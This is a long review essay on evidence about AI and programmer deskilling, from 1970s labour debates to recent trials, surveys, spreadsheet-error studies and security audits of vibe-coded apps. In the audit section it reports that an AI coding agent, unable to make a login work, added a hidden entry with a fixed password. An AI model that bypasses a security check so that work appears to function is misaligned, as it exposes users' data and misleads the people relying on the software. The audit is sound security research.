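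The finding about ordinary users is firmer, but the effect is small. They still learned, but made 6% less progress. That figure might be too low, because people who use AI for practice could also use it in Codeforces contests and earn ratings that overstate their skill.

Chess players have trained with computers for longer than programmers have used AI assistants. According to research that Yao cites, this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, and weaker players gained most. But players still have to think of every move because the computer replaces their opponent, while a coding assistant can do the programmer's own work.

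### Do professionals lose skills they already had?

All the evidence since the Trio trial concerns people who were still learning. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in medicine between missed learning, which researchers call "never-skilling", and skill loss, which they call "deskilling". To show skill loss, a study has to measure people who already have the skill, then measure them again without AI after they have worked with it.

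Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after several clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

The study's design doesn't justify the conclusion that Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* draws from it, that doctors who routinely used AI "performed worse if access to the technology suddenly disappeared". *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) objects that comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them. If the later patients were healthier, or the doctors busier, the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Comparing with clinics that hadn't yet introduced AI would help, since a similar fall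 there would point to some other cause.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but got used to an alert and looked less carefully without one. Inattention would be just as bad for the patient as lost skill, but much easier to correct. Researchers could distinguish it from a loss of skill by following the doctors for some weeks without AI, because attention should recover faster.

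Performance without AI can drop quickly for reasons other than forgetting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI did worse on these and gave up more readily. People don't forget fractions in one sitting, but the group without AI had just practised on 12 problems by hand, and those who suddenly lost the assistant may also have felt less inclined to try.

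By contrast, a longer trial by Autor and colleagues, which Yao summarises, found some benefit from AI. Practising patent lawyers used it for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't, so they seem to have learned from it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The results fit fairly well with Carr's fear that automation helps the master and harms the apprentice, although three months may be too short for a senior lawyer to lose any skill.

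Programmers say in interviews that their own skills have faded, but a proper test would need to measure the skills of experienced programmers, have some of them work without AI for a year, and then measure everyone again. METR's second trial suggests this would be hard. It offered $50 an hour, and a growing share of developers still didn't want to do even half of their work without AI. The few who would accept a year without it would not be typical. The test will also get harder to run over time, as fewer programmers remain who haven't used AI.

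### Remedies that researchers have tested

Assistants that give hints instead of answers seem to prevent harm to learning more reliably than they improve it. Bastani and colleagues tested one in the same mathematics trial. Students who practised with it did better on the practice problems and avoided most of the harm on the exam, but they apparently learned no more than students without AI. In Munich, Iris, which also withholds solutions, had no advantage over ChatGPT or working alone.

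*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a system that puts learners in a scenario with a workbench for writing, running and correcting code. The system's designers randomly assigned 54 people to use it, an AI model acting as a teacher or an ordinary assistant. The new system produced the largest gains, both for people who started with little knowledge and for those who started with more. Each group had fewer than 20 people, though. There was also no group working without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the system beats ordinary practice.

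Having the learner do the work and the AI criticise it looks more promising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. Most of the measured abilities improved by about one standard deviation. An experiment with advertisements found that AI improved non-experts' work when it commented on their drafts, but lowered the quality of experts' work when it wrote the drafts. Neither study involved programming, where an equivalent would be an agent that reviews code but doesn't write it.

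Few employers would want that from an agent they had bought to write code. Mehra and colleagues propose a compromise called SHIELD, which monitors a coding agent's work for ideas the developer may not know. If the agent changes how a program retries a failed payment, for example, SHIELD queues a question about the new method for the developer to answer when convenient, then gives a short lesson if the answer reveals a gap. The researchers have built a prototype but not yet tested it on users. Anthropic also recommends the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which the Trio trial didn't test.

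All of these remedies take time. In the Trio trial, people who sought explanations took 22 to 24 minutes, while those who let the assistant do everything took 19.5. If those small groups are at all typical, an employer would have to let tasks take 13% to 23% longer to have programmers who understand the code, and some of those programmers would later take that knowledge to another company.

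## Interviews and surveys of programmers, 1977 to 2026

In the 1970s Philip Kraft, a sociologist, and Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, asked programmers and their managers how the job was changing. Kraft's *Programmers and Managers* (1977) and Greenbaum's *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979) both concluded that managers were using new methods to replace skilled programmers with cheaper ones. Since 2025 researchers have been asking programmers similar questions about AI. Interviews and surveys can cover things that a two-hour experiment can't, such as who gets the easy work and who teaches beginners. But they depend on what people notice about themselves and choose to say.

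### How managers might get cheaper programmers

Kraft applied Braverman's theory to software, arguing that companies make money by lowering the cost of labour and that managers had therefore set out to make programming simple enough for less skilled people. Both books drew on interviews with programmers and managers, according to Robert Glass's column *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering* in Communications of the ACM. Glass doesn't say how many people either author interviewed. Neither author was neutral. Kraft called himself a partisan on the side of the programmer. Greenbaum had helped run a group of computer workers who opposed the Vietnam War, according to Logic magazine.

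Kraft objected to several methods. High-level languages gave part of the work to a machine. Ready-made or "canned" programs let a company reuse code instead of paying somebody to write it. A chief programmer team put one expert in charge of a group of assistants, much as a surgeon leads an operating team. But he thought the centrepiece was structured programming, which builds programs from a few patterns, such as loops and choices, instead of jumps to any line. Here are two ways to find the highest of five temperatures, if MAX starts out very low:

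```
With jumps

  10  I = 1
  20  if TEMP(I) <= MAX, go to 40
  30  MAX = TEMP(I)
  40  I = I + 1
  50  if I <= 5, go to 20

Structured

  for each TEMP in the list:
      if TEMP > MAX:
          MAX = TEMP
```

A reader has to trace the jumps to find the loop in the first version, but can see it from the layout in the second. A manager can more easily give the second version to another programmer, or divide a large program among several people. But clear code also helps programmers avoid mistakes, so we can't tell from the method alone why managers wanted it. Kraft admitted that the people who invented these methods had not meant to deskill anyone.

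Three years before the book, Kraft (1974) described programmers as unusually hard to control in *Pushing Professionalism*. He wrote that programming was difficult to learn and even harder to do well, and that most managers couldn't tell a good program from a bad one. He judged methods such as modular programming and chief programmer teams partly successful at best. He thought managers were promoting "professionalism" instead, by which they meant job descriptions, training and certificates that employers would control.

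By 1977 Kraft was writing that most programmers simply carried out the work others assigned them. His interviews may have changed his mind, but three years is a short time for a whole occupation to change so much. The book also moves between what managers wanted and what they had achieved. In a passage that Ensmenger and Aspray quote, Kraft describes "elaborate efforts" to reduce programmers' skills, then says that most programmers had already sunk to subordinate roles.

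Both authors were surprised that programmers grumbled about these changes but didn't resist them. Kraft was "astounded" at how routinely programmers accepted their managers' view of the job, which he considered plainly wrong. This is awkward for a study based on interviews, because programmers may have failed to see what was happening to them, as Kraft believed, or they may have known their own work better than he did.

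### Dijkstra's review

In *A book review*, Dijkstra (1978) wrote that Kraft stated his thesis "almost without any supporting evidence", and joked that the book contained about as much evidence that its author was a secretly paid agitator as it did for the thesis. Dijkstra was not neutral either, since he had done much to develop structured programming and worked for Burroughs, a computer manufacturer.

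Kraft claimed that managers routinely replaced older programmers with younger ones to save money. Dijkstra couldn't believe this of any software manager he had met, because competent programmers were so scarce that replacing them would be foolish, though he allowed that he might never have met the average manager. Kraft also wrote that computer manufacturers were bringing closer the day when managers and clerks could replace most programmers, and quoted a technical article in support. Dijkstra said that nothing in the article, including the quoted paragraph, supported the claim.

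Dijkstra's own account was that machines had taken over much of the clerical tedium of programming because it was routine, leaving the parts that weren't. Meanwhile, society had become more ambitious about what it wanted computers to do. He concluded that the profession as a whole needed more intellectual sophistication than before. He added that Kraft confused creativity with "the erratic freedom of the undisciplined mind".

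Dijkstra and Kraft disagreed less about the facts than Dijkstra's tone suggests. Dijkstra accepted that older programmers might lose their jobs, but thought they would be people with little formal training, for whom the work had become too hard. He also accepted that employers divided up the work, and suggested that they might do so to let "the less gifted" contribute. That is close to saying that dividing the work lowered the minimum skill it required, which was part of Kraft's complaint.

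Dijkstra's explanation also holds only if the machine took over the easy part of the job, which many early programmers would have disputed. His evidence was no better than Kraft's, since he relied mostly on managers he happened to know.

### Surveys from the 1970s and 1980s

A few years before Kraft's book came out, Enid Mumford studied computer specialists. Ensmenger and Aspray report that most of the programmers in her 1971 study valued self-development, recognition and responsibility above pay. Mumford praised data processing as a field that had not accepted the ideas of Taylor's followers. Satisfied programmers could still have been losing skills, but programmers whose managers had reduced their work to a routine would probably not have praised its responsibility.

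Kraft and Mumford may also have been describing different workplaces. Ensmenger and Aspray write that programmers in small computer departments often did everything from finding out what users needed to writing the code, and enjoyed the work more as a result. Large government contractors had thousands of programmers working on a single system and struggled to keep them. Kraft's account of divided, routine work seems more likely to fit the contractors.

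Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, argues that Fortran and COBOL raised programmers' standing, although their promoters had hoped to eliminate the need for skilled programmers. The languages removed some of the tedium and left programmers more time for design and analysis, which had higher status. In the same period, most companies stopped formally distinguishing "coders" from "programmers". A rise in status would not show that programmers became more skilled.

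Kraft and a colleague, Dubnoff, later surveyed a random sample of software specialists in the Boston area, which is much better evidence than interviews with whoever agreed to talk. *The Information Systems Profession* (Orlikowski and Baroudi, 1988) reports the survey's findings on women. Women were overrepresented in maintenance and documentation, the two lowest-paid specialties. They supervised other people roughly in proportion to their numbers, but they rarely controlled budgets or planned a department's direction. Differences in education and experience didn't explain this.

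These findings support Kraft's claim that the occupation had a hierarchy with lower-paid work at the bottom. They can't show that the work had become less skilled, because that would require a comparison with an earlier date. Orlikowski and Baroudi complained in 1988 that hardly anyone had studied which skills these workers used or how those skills changed. They proposed following people over time, and expected the same job to lose some skills and gain others. They also pointed out that a skill can lose its value while a worker still has it, as when a programmer remembers COBOL but employers no longer ask for it.

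Nearly thirty years after the two books, Glass judged that most of their predictions had failed. Kraft had expected programmers' work to become increasingly fragmented, but software had grown more complex. Maintenance was supposed to be easy for bureaucratic managers to control, but it was still hard to control. Kraft had also thought that managers locked the computer room to separate planning from manual work, but computers were soon everywhere. Glass agreed, though, that managers had supported structured programming and similar methods partly to gain control.

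His strongest point is about maintenance, since a manager who can't control the work can hardly standardise it. The growth in complexity is weaker evidence than he thought, because software can become more complex overall while many of the people who write it do simpler work, as in the town where shopkeepers made their own web pages. He also counted the disappearance of structured programming against Kraft, but mainly the slogan disappeared. Java, for example, has no statement for jumping to an arbitrary line, so its programmers follow the method's main rule without thinking about it.

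### Anthropic questions its own engineers

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

About half of the respondents had answered a notice in Anthropic's internal chat channels, and the rest had replied to direct messages, which 69% of recipients ignored or declined. The interviewers chose the first 53 people who responded. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic sells the tool. The company acknowledges that respondents may have exaggerated the tool's benefits. The strongest models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since far surpassed.

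Many engineers said they could now do a wider range of work. One who normally wrote server code built a complex user interface that impressed the company's designers, and told them that Claude had done it. Others worked on databases or other code they would previously have been afraid to touch. The programmers Quispe and Xu followed similarly took up new languages.

The engineers also said they were getting less practice. Someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and gradually learns how the whole system works. With Claude, they often go straight to the fault. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now has to ask AI.

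More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they still had to check most of what Claude did. A security engineer described one of its proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might have and only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude and using it may cause those skills to fade. One engineer worried more about losing the skills to supervise Claude than about being unable to work alone. Some engineers solve problems without AI to stay in practice.

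Several engineers compared the change to earlier ones. One mentioned linked lists, the structure that held the temperature readings in the C program. Modern languages provide lists ready-made. This engineer was glad to have learned how linked lists work but would rather think about what the code makes possible. Another replied, in effect, that engineers lose something in such changes, because most lost their deep understanding of memory when they moved to higher-level languages.

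Both comparisons seem accurate about the past, but these engineers still had to check Claude's code, so neither comparison resolves the supervision problem. If later models need less checking, the comparison with linked lists will become more convincing.

One engineer said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if ever needed. Another objected that talk of "getting rusty" assumes coding will someday return to what it was before AI. The second argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how easily people relearn skills, which the study didn't test.

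Anthropic also examined 200,000 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, which gives some check on the interviews. Engineers said they usually kept design for themselves, although some called the boundary a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code tasks that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10%, and the average number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21. These figures suggest that interviews about delegation go out of date quickly, though they don't show that engineers had stopped designing.

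### Less debugging by hand

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, surveyed people online about their habits between June and September 2026, without limiting the survey to one company. They analysed answers from 48 people: 33 software engineers, 9 students and 6 researchers or teachers. Each person rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

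| Statement | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searches documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| Steps through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Controls the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Talks through problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Breaks a large problem into smaller parts first | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Loses track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
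| Finds and fixes bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

A debugger runs a program one line at a time and shows the value of each variable, so using it teaches a programmer what the code does. People said they fixed bugs about as often as before but used the debugger much less, presumably because they asked AI to find the cause. This is worrying because, in the Trio trial, people with AI did worst at finding faults.

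The fall in breaking problems into parts is less certain, because it failed the stricter of the researchers' two statistical checks. Mali and colleagues also say nobody knows whether this skill still matters to people who direct AI. It might matter more, and the developer in Microsoft's survey who thought agents suited experienced people would probably agree.

People with at least five years' experience rated all the statements an average of 0.64 points lower with AI, compared with 0.10 points lower for the others. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the less experienced group had only 14 people, 12 of whom had programmed without AI for two years or less. That group may have reported a smaller drop because they had fewer habits to lose, or because they had little to compare AI with.

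The researchers excluded nine people who had never programmed with AI but looked at their answers separately. They expected to fix far fewer bugs with AI, a drop of 1.78 points, while people who used it reported almost no change. Their fears may have been exaggerated, although people who expect a tool to harm their work are likely to avoid it.

The sample came from a university's email lists and from programming communities on sites such as Reddit, so it doesn't represent programmers in general. Mali and colleagues also describe a larger survey of 3,380 developers by Zakharov and others, in which experienced developers more often saw AI as a junior colleague and less experienced ones mainly saw it as a teacher. If both groups are right, AI has taken over the roles of junior colleague and teacher, which people used to fill and which depended on each other.

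### How a junior becomes a senior

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, studied what happens to juniors when AI does their work. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea, all from their own networks, for about 50 minutes each. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience. The other eight, whom Yu and Moon call juniors, were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work as engineers.

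The senior engineers described how they had learned. One began with minor tasks, did them carefully and studied tutorials in his own time. His seniors came to trust him and gave him harder work. Another started as a part-time developer who wrote code as instructed, tested it and debugged every day. In both accounts, the beginner learned from small tasks, which also let others see what the beginner could do.

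Most of the seniors said they now did such tasks themselves with AI. One of them, a startup founder, had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and said it had made no difference to productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior could do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. But a few months without juniors is too short a time to show the problem that worried him later in the interview, when he asked who would become the next senior and said that nobody had a solution.

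An engineer at a large company disagreed. He could also do most of the juniors' old tasks, but said juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors in large companies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparing one engineer with one founder.

All eight juniors said they could now get good results at university without the struggle they remembered. One had taken two similar courses and got the same grade in both, but felt he had learned much more in the one where he did the work himself. In the other, he had mostly become better at using GPT. He had tried to do his assignments alone until classmates who used AI began to get nearly perfect scores. Yu and Moon call the comparison between the two courses nearly controlled, which is too strong because the courses covered different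 material and he judged his own learning.

He still describes a grading problem that students can't solve individually. A student who works by hand may learn more but gets a lower mark than classmates who don't, and future employers see the mark. One senior said that employers should give credit for direct experience with real data, and also that companies could no longer wait for juniors to acquire experience.

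A junior and a senior independently gave almost the same description of what juniors lacked. The senior said experienced people know how work should not be done, and the junior said he had seen only good examples and didn't know what bad ones looked like. However, the juniors had never held the jobs whose lessons they supposedly lacked.

### When good work no longer shows who did it

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software under the guidance of experienced mentors. Some later become mentors themselves. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI was changing the programme. They read 15 discussions, with 194 replies, from the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. They chose interviewees with different amounts of experience and different opinions of AI, but interviewed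 no newcomers. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme.

Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small first tasks, but both had become poor evidence. One mentor received proposals that still contained a chatbot's remark, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another accepted an applicant with a good proposal, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A third asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. One newcomer said they would send no more code until an AI usage limit reset.

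These stories suggest that some newcomers knew very little, but they don't show that newcomers in general were learning less than before. AI makes it easier to apply. Suppose 20 capable people and 10 weak ones used to apply to a project, and now the same 20 capable people apply with 80 weak ones whose proposals look just as good as theirs. The mentors would meet many more people who couldn't do the work, even if nobody had lost skills or learned less.

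The mentors had to spend more time checking contributions. One reported a contributor who submitted 5,000 lines and expected a review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor disclosed using AI, because he ran extra tests. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work. AI also helped mentors prepare introductory material, summarise changes and give contributors immediate comments on their code.

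Some organisations banned AI for certain kinds of work, but mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something. Others allowed AI as long as contributors understood what they submitted. Xing and colleagues prefer the second kind of rule because a mentor can enforce it by asking why the contributor chose a method and how they tested it. The same conversation teaches the contributor, but it takes time and works best in person or on a call, since a contributor who answers in writing can ask AI for the explanation.

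### Fears then and now

In the 1970s Kraft, a sociologist, and Greenbaum, a former programmer, feared that managers would use simpler work to gain control and cut pay. The programmers they worried about, by their own account, mostly accepted what was happening. Now programmers themselves are worried, but about different things. The engineers at Anthropic and the students in South Korea mostly feared that they would stop learning or be unable to check a machine's work.

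In *On Twenty-Five Years With Braverman's 'Labor and Monopoly Capital'*, Greenbaum complained that people who argued about skill had lost sight of control. She thought researchers in the 1980s kept finding individual jobs that had gained skills but never drew "a map of the whole forest". A similar objection applies to the recent studies. Mali and colleagues asked about deadlines, feedback and control over the design of code, but not about who assigns the work or sets the targets.

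Employers' choices have changed as well. Kraft accused managers of replacing experienced programmers with cheaper young ones, whereas the Korean founder kept experienced people and let the young ones go. Babbage's reasoning about labour costs can explain both choices, since an AI subscription is now cheaper than a junior programmer. Braverman expected the cheapest workers to multiply because he assumed that people would do the simple steps, many of which a machine can now do.

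People in both periods had to compare the present with their memories of the past, and memory can make old jobs look better. Greenbaum reports that her son read a draft of one of her books and remarked that her generation had complained about its jobs and was now complaining that those jobs had disappeared. The 48 people surveyed by Mali and colleagues had the same problem when they rated programming without AI, especially if they hadn't done any for a year.

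People can also misjudge changes happening to them now, as the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. Missed learning is even harder to report because, as one of the Korean students said, "I don't know what I don't know."

Interviews also tend to reach people who still have the job or hope to get it. Yu and Moon spoke to the founder who had let his junior engineers go, but not to the engineers. The engineers could have said what they had been learning from the work and whether they had since found another place to learn it.

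## Software written by people who are not programmers

Interviews with programmers leave out people who write software but do not work as programmers, such as an accountant who builds a budget in a spreadsheet. IBM wanted scientists to write their own Fortran, and COBOL's designers hoped managers would read programs. Later toolmakers designed for people who did not want to learn programming.

### From BASIC to low-code

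John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz designed BASIC at Dartmouth College in 1964 so that students outside the sciences could use a computer. Home computers came with it from the late 1970s, and many owners learned to program by typing in listings from magazines. Once shops sold ready-made software, most owners no longer needed to program. BASIC was simpler than Fortran, but its users still had to write a loop to find the highest temperature in a list.

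Information systems professionals controlled office mainframes and rarely had time for all the changes users asked for, according to Burnett and Scaffidi's *End-User Development*. In the early 1980s, the consultant James Martin proposed a way to bypass these professionals in his book *Application Development Without Programmers*. He argued that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that people would have to put most computers to work without a programmer. He hoped they could do so with fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes the report they want and the system works out the steps. SQL, a database query language introduced by two IBM researchers in 1974, uses the same approach, and its designers also hoped that non-programmers would use it.

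Here is how to ask each for the station with the hottest reading:

```
Fourth-generation language (in the style of one called FOCUS)

  TABLE FILE READINGS
  PRINT STATION BY HIGHEST 1 TEMP
  END

SQL

  SELECT station FROM readings
  WHERE temp = (SELECT MAX(temp) FROM readings)
```

Neither needs a loop, but the SQL user has to put one query inside another because `MAX` alone returns the temperature without the station. Company data also sits in dozens of tables, and a query that combines two of them incorrectly can return plausible but wrong numbers. Professional programmers and trained analysts ended up writing most SQL, and much the same happened with fourth-generation languages.

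Low-code tools let users assemble an application from ready-made forms, tables and rules. The research firm Forrester named the category in 2014, although Microsoft Access had offered something similar since the 1990s. An office worker can build a form for holiday requests in an afternoon. But a rule that the tool's makers didn't foresee may still need code, for example one that stops two people from the same team being away together. Some companies employ specialists in a particular low-code tool to write this code.

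### What the spreadsheet got right

Burnett and Scaffidi call spreadsheets the first major programming environment for people who weren't programmers. VisiCalc, the first popular one, appeared in 1979 and helped sell early personal computers. A spreadsheet formula is a small program that takes values from some cells and puts a result in another, though VisiCalc's users may not have thought of writing one as programming.

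```
       A          B               D
  1    Station    Temperature     Hottest
  2    102        19              =MAX(B2:B6)   (shows 25)
  3    233        21
  4    408        25
  5    551        17
  6    714        23
```

The user types the formula and sees 25. If they correct the second reading from 21 to 31, the answer changes to 31 at once. They can find the station by looking along the row, without a nested query. They also know roughly what the answer should be. If they pick column A by mistake, the sheet shows 714 degrees, and anyone who knows weather will notice. The machine-code programmer who made the same mistake had no such display.

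Suppose the user then types a sixth reading, 28, into row 7. The formula still stops at row 6 and still shows 25, which is a believable temperature. Seeing the result immediately helps people catch wrong answers that look wrong, but it doesn't help much with wrong answers that look plausible.

### Counting people who don't call themselves programmers

In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that 55 million Americans would be doing "end user programming" by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, found that his method relied on undocumented factors he had set by judgment. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* explains that his figure was an estimate of computer users in businesses and assumed constant rates of computer use. Scaffidi and his colleagues instead used data and projections from the US Bureau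 of Labor Statistics to estimate the size of particular groups in American workplaces in 2012.

| Group | Projection for 2012 |
|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases at work | Over 55 million |
| People who would describe themselves as programmers | Over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | Fewer than 3 million |

The groups overlap, and the second 55 million figure is unrelated to Boehm's. Burnett and Scaffidi write that end users outnumber professional developers by 30 to 1, but that ratio compares professionals with everyone who uses a computer, including people who only read email. If the 13 million include the professionals, about ten million other people said they programmed, a little over three for every professional.

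That figure is probably too low, because many people who write formulas wouldn't call it programming. *End User Software Engineering* distinguishes professional programmers from end-user programmers by their goals. Employers pay professionals to ship and maintain software, while a secretary or accountant writes a program to get some other job done. But 55 million is surely too high, since many spreadsheet users only type numbers into a sheet that somebody else built. The true figure for 2012 was presumably in between, which is still a far larger democratisation of programming than Fortran or COBOL achieved.

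### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, brought together inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, most of them by commercial auditors. The inspections took several days per spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them. The error rate per cell was low. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. But if a final figure depends on *n* cells and each has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

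1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

At 3.9%, that comes to 63% for a figure that depends on 25 cells and 98% for one that depends on 100.

*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas in 50 working spreadsheets were wrong, compared with 5.2% of cells in studies that Panko had reviewed earlier. The average mistake affected about ten cells, probably because people copy formulas, so there were roughly 480 separate mistakes, or nearly ten per spreadsheet. The calculation above therefore exaggerates the risk, because it treats errors in different cells as independent.

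Auditors disagree widely about how many of these errors matter. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two heads of auditing practices independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. The accounting firm KPMG counted only errors that would make a difference to decision makers and found them in about 90% of the spreadsheets it audited. "Make a difference" is a much looser standard than "show stopper", and companies may well send auditors the spreadsheets that already worry them.

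A spreadsheet error mattered when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank's own report described a risk model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rose from 10 to 12, the spreadsheet gave 2/22, or 9%, instead of 2/11, or 18%. The bank concluded that this had probably made the trades look less risky than they were. The formula didn't cause the loss by itself, but the error occurred even though the man who built the model was an expert in quantitative finance.

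Professional programmers make mistakes about as often as spreadsheet users. Panko cites four large collections of industrial code inspections with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Lines and cells are different units, but the rates are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that amateurs are simply careless. The bigger difference is in how the work is checked. Software companies often have teams inspect code, because a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. In experiments, people inspecting spreadsheets alone found 60%, and in one study experienced users worked faster but found no more errors. Panko therefore wants companies to inspect spreadsheets in teams as well. Professional software seems to be more reliable largely because of procedures like this, which no tool for beginners included.

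### Who builds software with AI, and what

Nobody has a good count of the non-programmers who build software with AI. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) points out that developers may not disclose that they used AI, or may submit its code under their own names. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) says that the company Lovable, whose tool builds web applications from descriptions, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day by early 2026. These are the seller's own figures, and the user count includes programmers and presumably people who tried the tool once.

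*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI, recruited through a website that pays research participants. A third had no programming training or professional experience, a third were novices and a third were professionals.

| Answer | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI to build things for hobbies or creative projects | 65% | 54% | 35% |
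| Uses it for a job or freelance work | 28% | 32% | 69% |
| Builds small scripts or automation | 52% | 65% | 70% |
| Builds web or mobile applications | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| Builds software for production use at work | 17% | 15% | 33% |

Most of the non-developers' projects seem more like spreadsheets than commercial products. Of the non-developers, 78% used ChatGPT, 6% used Claude and 2% used Cursor, so many of them probably copied code out of a chat window. People who use agents may build larger projects.

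*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with a background in educational management and no experience of software development who built an application for organising school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the application, tested it and had the bugs corrected. The study concludes that almost anybody can do this, but one person is weak evidence for that, especially since she had just finished an AI course and made more than 20 other things during it. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), which treats AI as the next step after low-code, mentions medical educators who made interactive simulations for teaching.

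The best evidence on whether such software lasts is indirect. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. About 96% were web applications. The typical one had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last recorded change. For two-thirds of them, that period was 30 days or less. Some of these projects were probably finished, some abandoned and some only just begun, but the dates don't show which. About 11% were live at a public address, though a live site may have no visitors. The collection also includes work by professional programmers and leaves out tools that people run privately on their own laptops.

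### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the live web applications at random and looked for security flaws. Two AI agents, each using two sets of auditing instructions, produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and discarding flaws that an attacker couldn't exploit, two of the researchers checked the remaining cases against the code and the live sites. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 (91%) of the applications and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. In 64% of the applications, people could reach data or functions that should have been closed to them.

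The audit had no comparison group of similar applications written by hand, so it doesn't show how much of this is due to AI. Small websites that people build in a hurry may not be much better. The selection also favoured projects whose code people had barely changed. Although the 91% is close to the 94% for spreadsheets, a flaw in a public website can expose strangers' data, whereas a wrong formula mostly harms the people who rely on that spreadsheet.

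The examples show how the flaws got in. One application looked up the email address of anyone who tried to log in, then let them in without checking a password; a comment in the code marked the check as still to be added. In another, the agent couldn't get the login system to work, so it added a second way in with a fixed password. In a third, a new check on who could use one group of functions was never added to 11 older functions. Flaws of this third kind, in which a change is made in only part of the program, accounted for 110 of the vulnerabilities and are as much a maintenance problem as a security one. In a fourth case, the flaw was in the instructions, which the agent followed by hiding a secret key with a Caesar cipher, a method that shifts each character along by a place or two.

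In another scan, the security firm RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items built or hosted with Lovable, Replit and two other services, according to Michels and colleagues. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. This is far below the 91% figure because RedAccess counted data that was already exposed, not every way an attacker might get in. The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. In February 2026, another security firm found that Moltbook's database was open, exposing 1.5 million access tokens.

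### Making a program and judging it

Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers, novices and professionals all thought AI's code was useful but often flawed. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they couldn't understand the code. The researchers call AI coding "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to evaluate it.

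In a further analysis that accounted for how people used AI and how much they coded without it, the label "professional" or "non-developer" no longer predicted who checked. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. This could mean that coding by hand teaches people to check, or that careful people do more by hand. The survey relies on what people said about themselves, and the labels were shaky, since a quarter of the 96 people whose answers could be compared had put themselves in a different group four weeks earlier.

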